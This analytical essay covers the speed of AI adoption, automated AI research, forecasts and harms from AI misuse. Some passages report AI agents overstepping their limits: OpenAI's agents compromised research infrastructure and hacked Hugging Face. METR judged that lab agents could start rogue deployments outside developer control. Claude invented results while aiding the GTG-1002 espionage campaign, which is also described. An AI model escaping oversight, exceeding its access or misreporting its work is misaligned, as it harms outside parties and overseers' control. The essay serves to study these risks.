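The AI companies are the fastest adopters on record. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company published in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If it was 3%, a logistic curve through the two figures rises from 10% to 90% in about fourteen months. The same method gave about eight years for American firms, based on Census figures that count any use of AI.

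Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming vary widely, and the share of code it writes does not measure this. In a randomised trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a later METR study, AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thinks this estimate is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own employees in April 2026, their average estimate was a fourfold speed-up.

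The trial is a reason for caution about the survey, because programmers in the trial misjudged whether AI tools sped them up or slowed them down. Anthropic's employees also have more reason than most to think well of Claude. But the tools in the trial were more than a year older than those Anthropic was using, so the true figure in 2026 could easily be well above METR's.

AI has also begun to do some of the research. Karpathy cut the training time of his small model to just over two hours, then gave the job to an AI agent. Within a week the agent had cut it by a further 18%, to one hour and 39 minutes, by making routine adjustments that he had missed. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a way to save 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Both systems made useful gains on problems where a computer can score each attempt within minutes or hours. The Hindustan Times suggests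 it may be some time before an AI system can negotiate to buy a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

There are good reasons to doubt that other industries will follow the same path. Anthropic's staff know Claude's faults better than any customer could, and they can ask the people who built it to fix them. The company needs no purchasing committee and doesn't have to worry about revealing its secrets to an AI supplier. Its main product is software, which is entirely digital and can be tested immediately. Alexander argues that worries about slow diffusion don't apply to the laboratories because they are lightly regulated and extremely skilled at using AI, but these are equally reasons not to treat them as typical.

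### What bottlenecks do to speed

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how far the parts of a job that AI does not speed up limit the total gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 - a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI takes over half the work and does it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast.

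| Share of work AI takes over | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Both camps can find support in this table. When AI does 50% of the work, making it a hundred times as fast instead of ten times hardly helps, because people still have to do the other half. Narayanan's account of software engineering is an example. If writing code is a third of the job and AI makes it instantaneous, the job goes only 1.5 times as fast. But between 95% and 99%, automating a few more tasks multiplies the gain. A period of modest improvement could therefore end quite suddenly.

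A CSET report quoted in the Hindustan Times raises the possibility that AI could make research a thousand times as productive as research by people alone. That would require people to do no more than a thousandth of the original work, even if AI did the rest instantly, so one slow approval process might be enough to prevent a gain that large.

The bottleneck formula assumes that each part of the work has to wait for the others. *AI 2027* instead treats overall AI progress as the sum of separate contributions from algorithms and computing power. In June 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain's research into algorithms goes ten times as fast, while its supply of computing power grows at the normal rate. Each had previously contributed about half of all progress, so the scenario gives an overall speed-up of about 5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5), whereas the bottleneck formula would give 1.8.

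Adding the two makes sense if better algorithms improve AI even without more chips. The bottleneck formula fits better if researchers need large experiments to find those algorithms. OpenBrain has this problem to some extent. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of its best model, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about fifty times as fast. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress by only fifty times, because they are short of computing power for experiments. One of the largest uncertainties in the debate is how severe that shortage would be.

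### Growth models and adoption lags

Some forecasters model these assumptions explicitly. According to Sarma and colleagues, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model takes as inputs how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. In the model, AI that does part of the research speeds up the development of AI that can do more of it. Under many assumptions, AI goes from helping slightly with research to being able to replace researchers entirely within a few years.

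Such a model lets the adoption lag shorten as AI improves, rather than fixing it at a number of years taken from history, because the same feedback that speeds up research can also speed up adoption. That is a reasonable way to represent the fast view, but it assumes much of what the slow view disputes. Sarma and colleagues warn that the model's results depend mostly on its assumptions about automation, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested it.

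How much AI adds to output each year depends on how quickly firms adopt it. Suppose AI could do half of every firm's work ten times as fast, so that a firm that fully adopted it would produce 1.8 times as much with the same staff. Suppose also that firms use all the time they save to produce more, and that the technology stops improving. Total output would then be 8% higher than without AI when 10% of the economy has adopted it, and 74% higher at 90% adoption. If adoption takes eight years to rise from 10% to 90%, AI adds about 6% a year to output over that period. If it takes 31 years, as it did for electric motors in factories, AI adds about 1.5% a year.

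The eight-year estimate is based on a count of firms that use AI for anything, and deep adoption would surely take longer. But even the slow scenario would roughly double recent American productivity growth for a generation. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the delay, AI can still transform the economy, as they expect.

The AI Futures Project's own model forecasts what happens inside one company, which avoids most of the problem. Its main milestone, the automated coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This can happen without any other firm adopting AI.

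The simplest version of the model takes AI's present speed-up of coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The answer is sensitive to the starting figures:

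| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Time until the speed-up is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2, his best guess | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4, Anthropic's staff survey | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The doubling times are as uncertain as the speed-ups. They are based largely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who estimated a speed-up of 1.25 in one round and 4 about seven months later. The earlier figure is a median among the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo allows for some of this uncertainty by choosing a slower doubling time than the surveys imply.

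The full model can also use METR's task lengths or AI companies' revenue instead of the coding speed-up, and all three methods give similar dates. The team finds this somewhat encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because the same people chose the inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The team recently added a different kind of lag to the model, the time OpenBrain-style companies need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

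### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The result depends on the method of averaging. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while treating them individually gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because nearly half of them were about computing power.

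OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that personal assistants would struggle to find users.

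In its later update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%. It also listed some predictions that were wrong. China does not seem to have merged its AI companies' work into one national project in mid-2026, as it does in the story, and public interest in AI had grown much less than predicted, according to the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

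This is a respectable record for such a specific forecast, even allowing for the forecasters having graded themselves. But it provides little evidence about the predicted acceleration that made the scenario famous. *AI 2027* explains that its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in a straight line, and that the acceleration starts in 2027. Progress at three quarters of the predicted speed is what one would expect whether the acceleration is late or never comes and the existing trends continue.

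### Current forecasts and their conditions

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability. Each also has conditions attached that are easy to miss.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder at one AI company | Median of mid-2028 | Unclear at the time whether it allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
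| Brendan, AI Futures Project, Q2 2026 update | The same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, 2026 | AI that can create its successor with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | Concerns ability, not use |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | Median of about 2033 | The site's own criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions |
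| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 | The wording of the question |

Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought it forward from late 2029. The team's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and said that they now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They are therefore not predictions of when the event will happen, and anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would need to allow more time.

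The most aggressive forecast is Anthropic's, and its deadline is near. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI.

The researchers in the 2023 survey also gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after the date in the table. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability, so the gap could be read as an estimate of the adoption lag. But elsewhere in their report they treat the gap as an effect of how the survey framed its questions. If wording alone can move the answer by decades, the gap is poor evidence of how long AI would take to spread.

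Words like "slow" also need care. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. By this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast no takeoff at all.

Direct forecasts of diffusion are scarcer and vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. The other sceptics Sarma and colleagues describe expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, even if the technology arrives early. A view between the camps is also possible. If Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is right, and other firms then adopt such systems at the pace the Census figures suggest for simpler ones, they would be in use across most of the economy by the second half of the 2030s. That would be several times faster than electricity spread,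 though nearly a decade later than in *AI 2027*.

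## Does harm from AI wait for wide adoption?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor came close to arguing that if advanced AI takes decades to spread through the economy, its dangers will probably take decades to arrive too. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that benefits and risks both arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and concluded that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects on the world.

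They reasoned that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagined a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally and ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a consequential job. Slow adoption would filter out dangerous systems and give regulators time to act.

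In 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economic argument but was much more worried than they were about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They explained that only their forecast for jobs depends on slow diffusion. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, because an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI.

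They say they argued this all along, which is partly true. The 2025 essay already had a separate argument about misuse, and an attacker who uses a model has in a sense deployed it. But their conclusion about the speed of progress no longer holds after this change. If attackers can use a new capability within months of its invention, the speed of invention largely determines how soon they will have it.

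### Accidents grow with use

The 2025 claim fits ordinary accidents best. An agent that sometimes pays invoices twice does no damage at a firm that doesn't use it. The expected number of accidents is roughly the number of tasks people delegate multiplied by the share that go wrong. If delegation grows tenfold while the error rate halves, accidents will increase fivefold. Hours of use are therefore a better guide to this kind of harm than the number of adopters.

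Firms also have a reason to prevent accidents, since they often pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with better safety records have generally done better. Waymo leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these three companies and Tesla are not much evidence, and car crashes are unusually easy to trace to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and market pressure has not made companies careful.

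They also allow for an exception to gradual growth. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single fault could destroy a catastrophic amount of data. There may therefore be more accidents as more people use AI, and the worst of them will be larger if many of those people rely on the same system.

### Misuse needs only access

A criminal group that wants to use AI needs a capable model, someone who can operate it, and a target. The group can sometimes misuse a closed model, but the developer can monitor users and ban them. Nobody can monitor or ban a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A developer's safeguards can therefore keep a capability from criminals for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

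Epoch AI, a research group, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published tests of hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, contains a newer estimate for hacking.

| Source | Ability compared | Period or model | Lag |
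|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The test is lenient because the open model had to win in only 5% of the repeated estimates that Epoch used to allow for uncertainty. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months.

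AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the model would fare against a well-guarded company.

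Epoch's figures for general ability may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves.

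Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two of those, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

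The lag also depends partly on developers' choices. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's parameters while it completed safety work. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot take them back.

Running the largest open-weight models also takes expensive hardware, but this only delays access for people with ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. That is far shorter than the roughly eight years American firms would need to go from 10% to 90% adoption at their recent pace.

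Access to AI is not enough for a biological attack, which, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The lag figures don't measure these other requirements. The claim that misuse needs only access holds best for crimes that people can commit entirely by computer.

### Some harm comes before release

AI systems can cause harm autonomously before they have any customers. The main incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training at the companies that build AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models had also hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

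The filter that Narayanan and Kapoor describe works poorly in such cases, because the damage happens during testing. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model can break into networks has to let it try, often before anyone knows how it will behave. OpenAI had no right to experiment on Hugging Face, even though testing is meant to find faults early and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards.

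Laboratories now run agents on a large scale. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so the number of dangerous actions could be higher or lower. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of them.

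For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined what such agents might do if they turned against their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made the deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become more plausible within months.

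Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Each of the four could have left METR's exercise without the public being told, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

An AI system in a laboratory could cause serious harm by acting autonomously, even while most firms still had no use for AI. Wide adoption would still matter, because an agent that escaped its developer's control could do more damage if other agents already ran payrolls and power grids.

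### Why slow adoption can make misuse worse

Slow diffusion gives society more time to prepare for accidents, but it can make misuse worse, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies have not yet repaired, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Even careful companies can be slow to repair flaws, because they often have to test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require them to take a system offline.

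Attackers can move much faster than the organisations they target. Digital Today cites Google's finding that attackers exploited one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in less than ten hours. Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

The cost of this delay is easiest to see in an illustrative example. Suppose 1,000 organisations need a new defence against an AI capability, and they adopt it evenly over T years. Attackers gain the capability after four months, or a third of a year. At that point 1,000 × (T - 1/3) / T organisations are still unprotected, and the number falls steadily to zero over the remaining T - 1/3 years. The total exposure is half the product of the two:

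unprotected target-years = 1,000 × (T - 1/3)² / (2T)

If adoption takes five years, 933 organisations are unprotected when the attackers arrive, and their exposure totals about 2,180 target-years. Replacing 1/3 with 7/12 in the same formula gives the result if attackers have to wait seven months.

| Time defenders take to adopt | Attackers wait 4 months | Attackers wait 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2,180 | 1,950 |
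| 1 year | 220 | 87 |

Slow adoption makes the exposure about ten times as large. Delaying attackers by three more months cuts the exposure by about 60% if defenders take one year to adopt, but by only a tenth if they take five. Holding a capability back therefore helps much more when defenders use the time, which matters for the choice between nonproliferation and resilience.

The example assumes that the defence works perfectly and never goes out of date, and that all attackers gain the capability on the same day. In practice, each new generation of models may require another round of defences. Lower exposure also does not necessarily mean less harm. If criminals can manage only 50 attacks a year and half the targets are protected, they may just aim all 50 at the other half.

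### When defenders get the tools first

The exposure could be much smaller if defenders get a longer head start or protect many organisations at once. If a software company repaired its product automatically for 600 of the 1,000 organisations before the attackers arrived, and the other 400 still took five years, total exposure would fall from 2,180 to about 870. If all 1,000 were safe within four months, it would be zero.

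Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of defence. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that AI agents could go further and let organisations repair flaws in the software they buy without waiting for the vendor.

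Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. But Hugging Face is an AI company with plenty of expertise, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

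Finding software flaws faster helps only if the fixes reach the people who need them. Anthropic found that its models could use a published fix to work out how to attack systems that did not yet have it. Epoch AI later reported that an open-weight model could do this before users had received the fix. Publishing a fix quickly can therefore increase the danger for a customer that takes months to install it.

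## How much harm comes from people misusing AI?

Criminals may get a new AI capability within months, but how much harm they do with it depends on more than how soon they get it. Three kinds of evidence help in estimating that harm. Police and company records document past harm, but rarely show what AI contributed. Tests can isolate AI's contribution, but they leave out real-world obstacles such as a bank's fraud checks. Scenarios cover the worst possibilities, such as the deliberate release of a virus, but rest mostly on judgement.

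In each case, only the harm that AI adds should count. If a scammer uses a chatbot to write letters that work no better than his own would have, he has misused AI, but AI has not made anyone worse off.

### Fraud and impersonation

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of all complaints. They involved reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

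| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
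| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference arises because investment fraud, which has a far larger average loss than most other crimes, makes up a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

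The true total could be higher, because the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. It could also be lower. The count covers any complaint with AI-related information, which might include complaints about a fake fund that only claimed to trade with AI.

AI seems mainly to help fraudsters do more of what they already did. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of them to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These workers befriend victims online and steer them to fake trading platforms. With a chatbot, these groups can hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently.

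Reported losses from all internet crime rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all the losses reported as AI-related, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. AI's real contribution could be larger if many victims didn't notice that AI was used, or much smaller if most of the scams would have worked without it.

Convincing fakes do not automatically bring in much money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Yet reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, were little more than $5 million. Many victims are probably too embarrassed to report the scam, but the caller also has to find a recording of the person to imitate, reach that person's relative and get paid before anyone checks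 the story.

### Sexual images made without consent

Money is a poor measure of this kind of abuse, and there are no good official counts. The most useful figure in Bengio and colleagues' review comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The figure excludes victims who never found out, but a survey on this subject may also attract people who have experienced the abuse. In Britain, 15% of adults say they have seen pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

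Most of the victims are women and girls. The vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. The FBI's data include 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, but there is little reason to think pupils or their parents would report such a case to an internet crime centre.

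AI has probably added more harm through fake nudes than through fraud. People could fake photographs long before AI, but doing it well took skill and time. Many of the new tools are free and anonymous, and anyone with a picture of someone can use them. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake, so the harm doesn't depend on fooling people.

### Influence operations

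Evidence of harm is weakest for political propaganda. When AI companies investigated covert campaigns that had used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely, according to Bengio and colleagues. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated.

This makes sense if writing was never the expensive part of a propaganda campaign. A government that wants to influence a foreign election can already pay people to write posts, and its main difficulty is getting anyone to read them. But the evidence is incomplete. AI companies can see what a propagandist wrote but can't tell whether it changed what readers believe, and the most convincing AI-written posts are the least likely to be flagged.

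### Cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

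Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking in and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The campaign still counts as misuse because the operators intended the harm.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The group was already professional and well funded, and it relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. AI seems to have saved the group labour more than it gave it new abilities. Anthropic published no comparison with the group's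 earlier campaigns, so it is unclear whether a handful of successes among 30 targets was better than usual.

More groups were working this way by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took over a terabyte from a technology provider. In another case, they used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

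Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its earlier report of the same name, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), supports this with the case of a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The largest thefts of 2026 are weaker evidence, because ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

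*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. The risk score combines the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. It helped 69% of them build their tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

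All of this comes from one company's view of its own customers. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in cyberattacks, but consider it uncertain whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Victims' reports cannot resolve this uncertainty. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, but victims usually have no way of knowing how the attacker wrote the software.

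### What models can do in tests

Tests suggest that AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend in how much hacking they could do without human help. AISI's simulated attack on a company network is a better guide to real attacks than a set of short puzzles, but it has no defenders, so it mainly shows what could happen to a neglected network.

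AI systems can now persuade people more effectively than human experts can. Most of the studies in Bengio and colleagues' review compared AI with ordinary people, or measured what participants said they believed. In one of them, AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 percentage points and genuine covert propaganda by 23. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which AI was compared with experts. The AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

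That result probably matters more for fraud than for elections. A romance scammer already has the victim's attention and needs only to persuade them to pay, while a propagandist must first get the attention of millions of uninterested people. Still, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and probably few of them had a relative urging them to end the conversation.

The most surprising result comes from biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core of the work, which was the main outcome, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

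These numbers are too small to rule out a useful gain. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an AI-driven rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, which is 1.4 times as high. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial is reassuring about those models but provides little evidence about the ones available in late 2026.

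Developers have been more cautious than this result would suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WDBO, that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to such weapons. Neither is evidence that anyone came close to making one.

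### From a small gain to a catastrophe

The expected deaths from mass-casualty attacks using AI depend on how much AI improves attackers' abilities, which is uncertain, and on how many people would try, which is even more uncertain. Suppose 100 groups attempt a biological attack over a decade, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to about 1.4%. If a successful attack would kill ten million people, the additional 0.4 percentage points amount to 40,000 expected deaths.

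If AI also made such an attack look feasible to ten times as many groups, the chance of at least one success would be about 13%. These inputs are all invented, and nobody has reliable values for the real ones. But the example shows why a laboratory trial cannot settle the dispute about catastrophic misuse. A trial measures how well people do when a researcher asks them to try, but not how many would try without being asked.

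### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The harm from a new AI ability depends on the offence-defence balance. A financially motivated attack is worth attempting if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost. AI can reduce the cost and raise the chance of success, while defences reduce that chance.

Phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or a payment, is a simple example. Suppose a personalised email costs a criminal $5 worth of time, one in 400 succeeds, and each success brings in $1,000. The average email earns $2.50, so he loses money. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, he makes a large profit. If a better filter then stops 99% of his emails, the average one earns 2.5 cents and he loses money again. If the filter stops only 90%, the average email earns 25 cents and he still makes a profit.

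In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. They point out that a request's harmfulness often depends on context the model does not have. The same persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, so a model strict enough to refuse the criminal would also refuse honest businesses. Spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in training models to refuse, mainly to hinder casual misuse.

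The GTG-1002 case partly confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Claude had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but each of the group's tasks looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, banned its accounts and notified the affected organisations. A company that hosts a model can look across thousands of requests and recover some of the context that any single request lacks. This monitoring is neither part of the model nor downstream in their sense, and it deserves more weight than they give it, although it does nothing about open-weight models.

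Downstream defences can also become less effective over time. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. Filters that recognise known programs are much less useful against such a group. Measures that limit what any intruder can do, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, should remain more effective.

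The most promising place to intervene against fraud may be the payment. About 74% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data involved cryptocurrency. The FBI says its Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. This kind of operation works the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

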